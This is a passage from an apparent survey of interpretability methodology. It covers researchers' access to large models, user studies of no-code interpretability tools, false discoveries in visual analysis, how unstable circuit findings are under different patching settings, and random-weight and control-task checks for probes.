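### Access to larger models

Interpretability researchers have often worked on models much weaker than the best ones available. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) selected, from the 411 works cited in a review of the field, the 184 papers that experimented on the internals of open-weight transformers. They looked up how the largest model in each paper scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%, even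 though better open models were available. The conference poster *NDIF* reports a 40% gap between the models researchers commonly study and frontier systems.

Because of the gap, even correct findings on small models may not generalise to much stronger ones. Researchers also can't use a weak model to study abilities it lacks, such as solving hard chemistry problems. The gap is therefore mainly a problem for claims about language models in general. The survey is more than two years old and relied on the citations in a single review, so the present gap may be different.

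Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering barriers partly explain the gap. Loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. NDIF's servers already have large models loaded, and according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers can use them for free. In the team's tests on models with at least 3 billion parameters, patching through NDIF was faster than loading and running the model separately. Researchers have used the service to study how models represent concepts across languages and reason about other people's beliefs. They can't use it on proprietary models such as Claude unless their owners agree to take part.

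In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report usage figures for a European version of NDIF, which they ran on eight GPUs at a university in Ansbach, Germany. For a pilot in May and June 2025, they received 29 applications and accepted 16 researchers from seven countries. Use grew over the six weeks, reaching more than 700 requests on one day in late June. About half of those who gave feedback estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Few participants gave feedback, and these proportions would fit a group of only six people.

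eDIF gave participants access to a model with 70 billion parameters, but they mostly chose GPT-2 or a model with 8 billion. The small cluster and the short pilot may partly explain this. Small models are also cheaper to run and easier to compare with earlier work. Shared servers may therefore close only part of the gap that NDIF found.

The pilot provides little evidence about beginners, because Heithoff and colleagues selected people with expertise in interpretability, who ran their experiments in code. The participants wanted no-code versions of patching, probing and steering. Everyone who gave feedback gave the highest possible rating to these features' potential to help students and non-technical colleagues. Some also worried that hiding the complexity would make results less transparent and harder to reproduce.

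### Understanding an explanation

ELIA is a web tool for people without that expertise. Its three pages show how a 7-billion-parameter model responds to a prompt. The first shows which words influenced the answer, the second shows which kind of task the model's activations most resemble, and the third traces a path of features from prompt to answer. Another AI model explains the charts in plain language.

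In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. In sessions of about an hour, the students used and rated ELIA's three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% of the questions right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels.

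This is weak evidence for that conclusion. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 18 people would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. The questions were also too easy to separate the groups, since novices missed less than half a question out of nine on average. The study had no comparison group without the written explanations, so students might have done as well with the charts alone. They also often relied on the facilitator for context.

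Even a perfect score would show only that a student understood the tool's explanation, which could be false.

Eidt and Feldhus tested accuracy separately, using an automatic checker that compares claims in the explanations with the underlying data. It approved 87% to 100% of the claims, depending on the type of analysis. But when a claim is too abstract to compare directly with the numbers, the checker queries the same AI model that wrote the explanation.

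The numerical checks can also mark a whole claim as verified when the numbers support only part of it. One explanation included the claim that the word "of" had considerable influence and helped the model connect "capital" to "France" and answer "Paris". The checker marked all of this as verified because the word's average influence score was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That score supports the claim that the word had influence, but not that it helped the model connect "capital" to "France".

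In a more demanding test, Eidt and Feldhus removed the features that ELIA had identified as important. This changed the model's output much more than removing random features did. The result is good evidence that the features matter, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct.

### Eight experts with a steering tool

Users who can change a model's activations themselves don't have to rely entirely on a written explanation. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only one of them had used steering before. They worked in SemanticLens, a web tool that ranks features by their influence on a prediction and provides a slider for each:

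new activation = activation × (1 + slider value)

A value of −1 switches the feature off, and a value of 1 doubles it.

In the first task, words written on an image misled CLIP about what the image showed. In the second, CLIP predicted lower-status jobs for women than for men. Participants first examined the ranked features without the sliders, then used the sliders to test their ideas. All eight corrected both faults, in an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. One participant corrected the first fault without recognising what was wrong or which feature was responsible.

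The sliders seem to have changed what participants based their trust on. Before using them, two participants expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Three also wanted outside validation, including one who asked for results on a full test set. Five pointed out limits to their causal conclusions without being asked.

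When the interviewers asked about risks, three participants worried that changing one feature might disturb others. Three warned that correcting one prediction might not help with other images, and two thought that steering too strongly could damage the model's performance. These concerns are sensible, but participants couldn't directly investigate most of them because SemanticLens tests one image at a time. One participant asked for a global score that would show whether a local correction was worth its effects elsewhere.

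The interviews also show how easily a successful intervention can seem conclusive. When removing a text feature corrected the model's prediction, one participant called this "a proof for the hypothesis". But another participant got the right answers by strengthening features related to bananas and cities. If both changes correct the prediction, the correction alone doesn't show what caused the error. Only one participant understood how the slider worked, while four thought it adjusted the model's weights.

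Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that both faults were easy to see in the images, so success on these tasks may not carry over to subtler faults. Each task also contained a real fault, so the study couldn't measure how often people report a fault that isn't there. The team knew of only two earlier studies that had measured the effects of steering on users.

### How often people see patterns that aren't there

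To measure false discoveries, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, generated data in which some apparent patterns were only noise. They gave the data to 28 students with a drag-and-drop chart tool. All the students had some experience of data analysis and had taken introductory statistics. Each had up to 15 minutes to explore an invented dataset about shopping or sleep and write down "any reliable observations".

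Because the team had generated the data, they could check every observation. The shopping data had 12 attributes, such as age and income, and only six of the 66 possible pairs had a real relationship.

The students reported an average of 5.5 observations each, and more than 60% of them were false. Nearly all the errors were reports of a pattern or difference that wasn't there. When students claimed to have found one, they were wrong an average of 74% of the time.

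Statistical tests removed most of these errors. When the team tested the students' observations on the same data, correcting for the number reported, the share of false discoveries fell to 11%. Testing on fresh data reduced it to about 5%.

The team also reviewed recordings and eye-tracking data with the students to identify comparisons they had made but not reported. They found about 22 per person, four times the number of reported observations. Including these in the correction worked almost as well as collecting fresh data. An interpretability tool could automate part of this by logging every patch a user tries, although it would miss comparisons the user makes just by looking at a grid.

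No one seems to have directly replicated this experiment, but Sarma, Pu and colleagues ran a preregistered follow-up, *Odds and Insights* (2024). They objected that Zgraggen's students had no incentive to be cautious and that the charts they saw did not show uncertainty. In the follow-up, 180 online participants judged which of 12, 16 or 20 sales regions were profitable on average, using data from 20 of the 200 shops in each region. Participants earned 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 for wrongly doing so.

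Participants who saw only the raw data points made more false discoveries than a statistical test with no correction for the number of regions. Those who saw confidence intervals or probability curves made fewer than the uncorrected test, but more than a test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In all three groups, over 25% of the regions they called profitable were not, although the points system was designed to keep the share below that level. Participants didn't become more cautious when they had more regions to judge. This suggests that error bars would help users of interpretability tools, but would not replace a formal correction.

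The type of task may also affect how often people make mistakes. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by Battle and Heer in which people used the chart software Tableau to answer specific questions and got at most 25% of them wrong. This figure isn't directly comparable with Zgraggen's, because it counts all wrong answers and the participants may have been more skilled. But it is consistent with the idea that people make more mistakes when they can report anything that looks interesting.

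Tools that suggest patterns to users could add to the problem. Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues illustrate this in *Towards Sustainable Insights* with a survey in which people who had been in a sauna were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a computer scientist, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. An AI agent that searches thousands of features for promising ones could offer a user many such correlations.

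These percentages don't apply directly to patching, because the share of discoveries that are false depends on how many real effects there are to find, and some patching effects are far larger than the patterns in these charts. But someone who opens a no-code tool without a hypothesis and writes down whatever looks interesting is working much as Zgraggen's students did.

### More users can also check more claims

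Wider access also lets more people expose false claims. Research groups without a large computer used to have to trust findings about a 405-billion-parameter model, but with NDIF they can test them. NDIF's software can store an experiment as a file, separate from the code that runs the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that without this separation, outside groups must recreate the original computing environment to repeat a large experiment.

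Even casual checks can add up. Suppose that each of 50 users has a 5% chance of exposing a false claim. If their checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Checks by different users may not be independent, because users who accept the same faulty default will make the same mistake. Someone who fails to repeat a result may also blame their own settings or never tell anyone. New users also make claims of their own. If claims and checks both grow tenfold with the number of users, the share of claims that someone has checked stays the same, but the number of unchecked claims grows tenfold.

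The argument is more persuasive for findings that other researchers build on, which are a small share of all claims and which people have more reason to check. If the number of users grows faster than the number of influential findings, each of those findings could receive more scrutiny even as the number of unchecked claims elsewhere increases. That would make a replication crisis less likely, since a crisis requires accepted findings to fail to replicate. But this depends on new users choosing to check existing work, and eDIF's request counts don't distinguish those checks from new experiments.

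### The missing comparison

To find out whether no-code tools cause more false findings, researchers would need to give novices and experts the same interpretability question, one with a known answer. Some people in each group would write code and the others would use a no-code tool. None of these studies made that comparison:

| Study | Participants | How they worked | Could it measure false discoveries? |
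|---|---|---|---|
| Heithoff and colleagues | 16 interpretability researchers | Code, on shared servers | No, they chose their own questions |
| Eidt and Feldhus | 18 students | Web tool with written explanations | No, it tested comprehension |
| Labarta and colleagues | 8 machine-learning researchers and engineers | Web tool with sliders | No, both tasks had a real fault |
| Zgraggen and colleagues | 28 students | Drag-and-drop charts | Yes, but not about AI models |
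| Sarma and colleagues | 180 people online | Ready-made charts | Yes, but not about AI models |

Researchers could create questions with known answers by building a small network around a circuit of their own design. They should also include a network that lacks the circuit, so that "there is nothing to find" is sometimes the right answer. For each group of participants, they could then record how many answers were wrong, how confident participants were and how many experiments participants tried before answering.

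Novices who write their own code would be the hardest group to set up, because many beginners can't program a patching experiment. Without a no-code tool, they might run no experiment at all, or ask an AI agent to write the code. A useful study would therefore include AI agents as a third condition, alongside no-code tools and hand-written code.

It would also have to be much larger than the existing studies of interpretability tools. If each person answers one question, reliably telling a 40% error rate from a 60% one takes nearly 100 people per group, or almost 400 for the four basic groups. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but finding enough experts could still be hard. When Heithoff and colleagues offered interpretability researchers across Europe free access to large models, 29 applied.

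## Circuit findings re-run under different settings

The result of a circuit search may depend on its settings, no matter who runs it. Several teams have tested this by changing a choice in the analysis while keeping the model and the behaviour fixed, and they often found a different circuit. How worrying this is depends on whether the different circuits describe different mechanisms or only different parts of the same one.

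### The first warnings

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic study of patching settings. They re-examined a well-known finding that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its early and middle MLP layers. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, as in the original study, the patching scores peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as another landmark, the peak was a fifth to half as high and no longer stood out.

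The original researchers had also patched several neighbouring layers at once. This usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than patching the same layers one by one and adding up the effects. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, though, since replacement words gave a sharper one in some arithmetic tasks.

The metric can also hide components. Some attention heads push the model away from the right answer, so patching should give them negative scores. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda detected one such head when they measured logit difference but missed it when they measured probability. After corruption, the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03 on average. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no patch could score lower than −0.03. The head scored −0.022, which was not low enough to pass their cut-off of −0.027, two standard deviations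 below the average.

Even the choice of which name to change affected the results. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the right name into the answer when they changed the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. All the heads they detected in the main comparison belonged to the published circuit for this task, so the settings mainly affected which heads they missed.

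Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the usual test of a finished circuit. Researchers ablate the rest of the model, replacing its activations with values that carry no useful information, and then measure faithfulness, here the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. The published circuit for the John-and-Mary task had scored 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, which values they inserted, and whether they ablated at every word. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Their review of seven earlier studies found that no two had used the same method.

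The order of the arithmetic also changes the score. In an invented example, the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Averaging the logit differences first gives 4 for the circuit and 5 for the model, a score of 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 67%, which average 133%. Averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores on the real circuit.

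Some of this disagreement arises because different settings test different things. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, so they could check each circuit against the right answer. One of these models calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. It has a connection whose only useful information is each character's position, which is the same in every text. If an experimenter swaps in the activation from another text, nothing changes, so the connection looks useless. If they set the activation to zero instead, they destroy the position information, and the connection looks essential.

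Both results are correct, because the first experiment tests what distinguishes one text from another and the second tests what the model needs to work at all. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three automatic search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

### How much the scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues traced the instability through an automated search, from the score of a single connection to the finished circuit. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters each. The tasks were the John-and-Mary task, choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt.

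For two of the tasks, the team calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, so a connection with an average score of 1.0 would commonly score anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 on a given prompt.

This is a serious problem for someone who patches one prompt at a time, but a much smaller one for someone who averages over many. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is a tenth of the standard deviation, or 5% of the mean. An error of that size could still move a connection across the inclusion threshold if its score was already close.

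Computing exact scores for GPT-2 small takes about 65,000 runs of the model per prompt, because it has 32,491 connections between components and each requires two runs. Most automated searches therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes in response to a slight change in an activation. Multiplying the gradient by the full size of the change gives a quick estimate, but it can be wrong if the output doesn't change linearly. With these estimates, the standard deviation across prompts often exceeded the mean. More prompts would reduce the random error, but not any consistent bias in the approximation.

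To see how the variation affects finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average. The Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits averaged 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that overlap if they shared about 72. When the team reworded the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, or about 89 shared connections.

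| Model and task | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, reworded prompts | Prompts on which resampled circuits disagreed with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Llama, names | 0.39 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Llama Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Llama, years | 0.42 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Llama Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.85 | 21% |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | Not tested | 8% |
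| Llama, verbs | 0.66 | Not tested | 80% |
| Llama Instruct, verbs | 0.69 | Not tested | 75% |

The two averages cover different sets of experiments, because the team didn't reword the prompts for the verb task. On the five model-task combinations tested both ways, overlap averaged 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for rewording. Surprisingly, rewording every prompt changed the circuits less than resampling did. The circuits from reworded prompts also matched the full models' answers more often, so the two experiments may have differed in more than the type of change to the prompts.

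Many of these circuits matched the full model poorly. On the names and verbs tasks, the resampled Llama circuits disagreed with it on 66% to 80% of prompts, and a researcher who checked their faithfulness would have had good reason not to publish them. Published circuits may therefore be more stable than the figure of 0.561 suggests. But a lower error rate didn't guarantee stability. The Llama Instruct circuits for the years task disagreed with the model on only 21% of prompts, yet had the lowest overlap in the table. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small's verbs circuit is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because that circuit consisted of a single connection under nearly every setting the team tried.

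### When only the method changes

The team also kept the prompts fixed and varied the search method. The most striking result came from Llama Instruct on the years task, where they varied two settings. They replaced a connection's normal activation with either an average activation or the activation from a corrupted prompt, and they combined the scores from different prompts by either adding them or taking the median.

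| Replacement | Combining scores | Connections in the circuit | Jaccard overlap with the first circuit | Prompts on which it disagreed with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | Sum | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| Corrupted prompt | Sum | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Corrupted prompt | Median | 10 | 0.086 | 20% |

Given the circuit sizes, an overlap of 0.571 means that all 16 connections in the second circuit were also in the first, so changing the replacement only made the circuit smaller. An overlap of 0.086 means that the first and third circuits shared only three of the 35 connections that appeared in either. Most of the disagreement therefore arose when the team switched from the sum to the median.

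That switch can matter so much because a connection may have a large effect on, say, 40% of the prompts and none on the rest. Its total score will then be high, but its median score will be zero. Users who choose the sum will therefore find connections that matter a great deal on some prompts, while those who choose the median will find connections that matter on most of them. Both are reasonable things to look for. The three circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, so a user couldn't have used that check to choose between them.

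GPT-2 small's circuit for the names task kept the same 20 connections under the same pair of changes, so the figure of 0.086 is close to the worst case. A difference in circuit size alone can also produce low overlap. In the base Llama model, one method found a circuit of seven connections for the names task and another found one of 448. All seven were among the 448, but the Jaccard overlap was only 0.016. Reports of Jaccard overlap should therefore include the circuits' sizes.

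When the team varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the years task, some parts of the circuit kept reappearing. Across 330 circuits, the search selected only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections at least once. One connection appeared in 92% of the circuits, and about 40 appeared in at least half. A user who reported those 40 or so as the core of the circuit would have stronger evidence than one who reported every connection from a single run.

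### All the combinations at once

Analysts who each make reasonable choices will differ in several settings at once. Mahale measured how much these differences would change their conclusions about GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, following an analysis plan registered before the main experiment.

Mahale's motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems reach decisions. A circuit can serve as evidence for this only if two competent analysts with the same model and software would write compatible statements. Mahale therefore wrote a program that converted each circuit into one of nine short statements about whether the behaviour lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

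The flip rate is the chance that two specifications, picked at random, give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all the statements) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, and n is the number that give a particular statement. The modal share is the proportion of specifications that give the most common statement.

Suppose ten analysts study the same model. Five conclude that a behaviour lies in early layers, three say late layers, and two say middle layers. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. The modal share is 50%. If nine of the ten had said early layers, the flip rate would have been 20% and the modal share 90%. Under Mahale's plan, the statements would count as unstable if the flip rate exceeded 20%.

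Among the 7,561 specifications that yielded a circuit, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%. With nine possible statements, the maximum flip rate is about 89%.

Standardising one choice at a time did not help much:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring connections | 70.2% |
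| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Different choices mattered most for the circuits' size and for the statements. Size depended mainly on the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt, and hardly at all on the metric. A standards body that looked only at variation in size might therefore standardise the ablation method, which would barely reduce the disagreement between statements.

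The two most common conclusions contradict each other. In 41.1% of specifications, the analysis located the behaviour in a distributed circuit in the early layers, and in 28.5%, in a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Much of this contradiction comes from circuit size. The threshold rule selected circuits with 10 to 10,000 connections, and the largest contain almost a third of the connections in the model. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same statement, and the counts imply that it was the one about early layers. These circuits account for most of the 41.1%. The sparse circuits seem to be mostly those with 20 connections or fewer. Both statements could be partly true if many early components prepare the information that a few late ones need to deliver the answer. But documentation that contained only one of the statements would still be misleading.

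Differences in size also help explain why the circuits seemed to have so little in common. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections. But 18% of all pairs compared a 10-connection circuit with a 10,000-connection one, and their overlap couldn't exceed 0.1% even if the larger circuit contained the smaller.

Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the preregistered threshold. This average combines large and small circuits, whose results differed sharply in a closely related calculation that kept size in the statement. No pairs disagreed among circuits with at least 5,000 connections, while 34% to 58% of pairs did among smaller circuits of equal size.

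Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same size. The flip rate was 27.5% for circuits the search found and 42.3% for random ones, so the search picks up real information about the model. Without the control for size, the found circuits looked less stable than random ones (73.2% against 67.7%). This was because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component in the model, so they all lead to the same statement.

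### How far to trust the 73.2%

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale preregistered a smaller replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the results appeared in August 2026.

Another weakness is that the study discarded 8,279 of its 15,840 specifications (52.3%) because no circuit met the threshold rule. The rule discarded 0.3% of specifications that used one metric, comprehensiveness, but 77.9% of those that used another, sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications, up from 25% in the original design. A more even mix could have produced a higher or lower flip rate.

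The grid also gives equal weight to every option, although researchers have reasons to prefer some. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, recommend logit difference, which accounts for only about a sixth of the remaining specifications. The 73.2% therefore measures disagreement across this grid. Real analysts might cluster around a few popular combinations and disagree less.

When Mahale used AutoCircuit, the library that Miller and colleagues released, one of its seven methods for scoring connections crashed every time on the library's own standard task. Someone who writes code would see the error and could look for the cause. The maker of a push-button tool would have to decide what to show users when a method fails.

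### Do different circuits do the same job?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers the strongest objection to treating these differences as failures. When a model has several routes to the same answer, a search that removes connections one at a time has to keep one route, and tiny differences between prompts can determine which. Two different circuits may therefore carry out the same computation.

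The researchers tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains unrelated words, A B C D, then distracting words, then A B C again, and the model should continue with D. They made separate sets of prompts from rarer and more common words, ran the search three times on each set, and collected 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same kind of prompt. Yet across the five models, circuits did almost exactly as well on the prompts from another run as on those from their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in most of the prompt sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also inserted the model's activations from a prompt with rare words into a run on common words, and vice versa. In all but the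 smallest model, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, so the model seems to represent the answer the same way for rare and common words.

To check that the test could also detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, with the first token showing which rule to use. In six of these models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components. The test detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

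A smaller test on subject–verb agreement supported the main result. The circuits were interchangeable on the copying task, with one notable exception. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but those from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the 7,561 specifications were not interchangeable. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt got the right answer only 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

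kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They were about equally accurate but were right on different prompts.

This is a fair reply for those circuits, but it doesn't refute the objection. The smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right on only 51% of prompts, about the same as guessing between the two names. Circuits that can barely do the task don't show whether good circuits share a mechanism. The largest circuits were right up to 95% of the time and still had a kappa below 0.05, but this means only that their few mistakes fell on different prompts. That could happen if different ablations disturb the same mechanism in different ways.

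Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, also weakens some of the evidence that different circuits do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model. The largest model's circuits were right about 88% of the time, and two unrelated circuits that accurate would agree on 79% of examples by chance. The tests on other prompts and the swapped activations are better evidence for the claim.

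The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly varied the prompts and kept a slow, careful search method, whereas Mahale varied nearly everything. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tested a fast gradient-based method, which did far worse. In the largest model, the fast method's circuits got 2% of the answers right, compared with 88% for circuits of the same size from the slow method. It seems that good circuits from one method can be interchangeable, but that switching methods can produce a circuit that doesn't work.

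The objection is also little help to anyone who has already published a specific list of connections as the location of a behaviour. Circuit searches produce this kind of claim most easily.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that existing search methods returned a single circuit for datasets that mixed two tasks, even though the model handles those tasks through different mechanisms. That circuit could be highly faithful despite combining both mechanisms. The paper proposes grouping prompts by how the model seems to process them, then searching for a circuit in each group. A user therefore can't assume that the variation is noise when circuits change with the prompts.

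### What a single default would hide

In Mahale's grid, the most common statement came from only 41.1% of the specifications. A tool with one default could bring the flip rate among its users close to zero without showing them that other settings produce different statements.

Tool makers have good reasons to prefer some defaults. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over probability, and replacement words over noise, because noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Miller and colleagues say that if a circuit is a set of connections, researchers should test it by ablating connections. Checking whole components is more lenient because it keeps every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, including those the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the lenient check raised the accuracy of the core circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points. A tool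 that uses this check by default could show nearly perfect accuracy for a circuit that hardly works by itself.

The correct value for other settings depends on the user's question. A circuit found by setting activations to zero includes the components the model needs to produce a name at all, while replacing activations with averages tends to isolate the components that determine which of the two names it produces. A tool could prompt the user, in plain language, to choose which of these to study before it selects an ablation method.

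Speed will also influence the choice of search method. The slow search in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or nearly ten GPU-hours each. Users won't expect to wait that long, so a web tool that searches for circuits will probably use gradient estimates, which vary more from prompt to prompt.

These results apply less directly to PatchLens, whose users don't search for circuits and so don't have to choose thresholds or ways of combining scores. But its users see one pair of prompts at a time, and even exact patching scores can vary a lot from one prompt to the next.

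Even a developer who chooses a default carefully could be misled by testing it on only one model. If the developer tried Méloux and colleagues' two changes on GPT-2 small's names task, they would get the same 20 connections each time and might reasonably remove both settings from the menu. A user who then studied how Llama Instruct compares years would get a circuit of either 28 connections or 10, depending on which settings the developer had kept, and could not discover that the two circuits share only three connections.

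## Probes and steering tested against controls

Probes and steering vectors are easier to check than circuits because researchers can compare them with controls. They can probe an untrained network, or compare a steering vector with a prompt that tells the model what to do. Re-running a circuit search with different settings can give different results, but it is hard to say which setting is wrong because nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2.

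### Reading sentiment from random weights

In a demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers randomized the weights of BERT, an early transformer, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions in which the activations varied, and some were significant at the 5% level. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen.

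A correction for multiple tests should remove these weak correlations, just as it removed the active voxels in the original salmon scan.

A probe can succeed even on a random network. Such a network still turns different words into different vectors, so a review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". A probe can learn that difference and use it to classify new reviews, which may lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network has learned something about sentiment. A stricter threshold can't expose this mistake, because the probe does beat chance, and cross-validation, the safer default that Murano offers beginners, can't expose it either, because the probe also works on new reviews.

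Comparing a model with random networks can expose this problem. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, the team trained probes on the normal BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. The normal model's probe beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the team couldn't statistically distinguish its performance from that of the random copies at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

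Two further tests had more positive results. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the usual baseline. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and remains after those vectors pass through random layers.

The last test concerned a well-known claim that language models represent where places are. The team trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for place names in the small model Pythia-160m. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and after the random layers the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones,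 and by the final layer the difference was far too large to be chance. The claim therefore survived this test, but most of the location information the probe found was already in the word vectors.

### Random labels

A probe can also succeed because it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and retrained the probe on these labels.

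They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real labels, but the results on random labels show that the large one can memorise almost anything. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0) than on real ones (92.3). Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

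The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A user comparing only accuracy would have chosen the first layer, whose advantage may come only from making individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, which makes it unlike the real task it is supposed to match. Selectivity is useful for comparing probes, but it doesn't measure how much linguistic information a model encodes.

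More recent controls test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the paper retrains the probes after shuffling the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they were using information other than position.

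### What a probe at 78% would show

Suppose a probe at layer 8 classifies 200 unseen reviews, half of them positive, with 78% accuracy. The same kind of probe gets 70% when the model's weights are random. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

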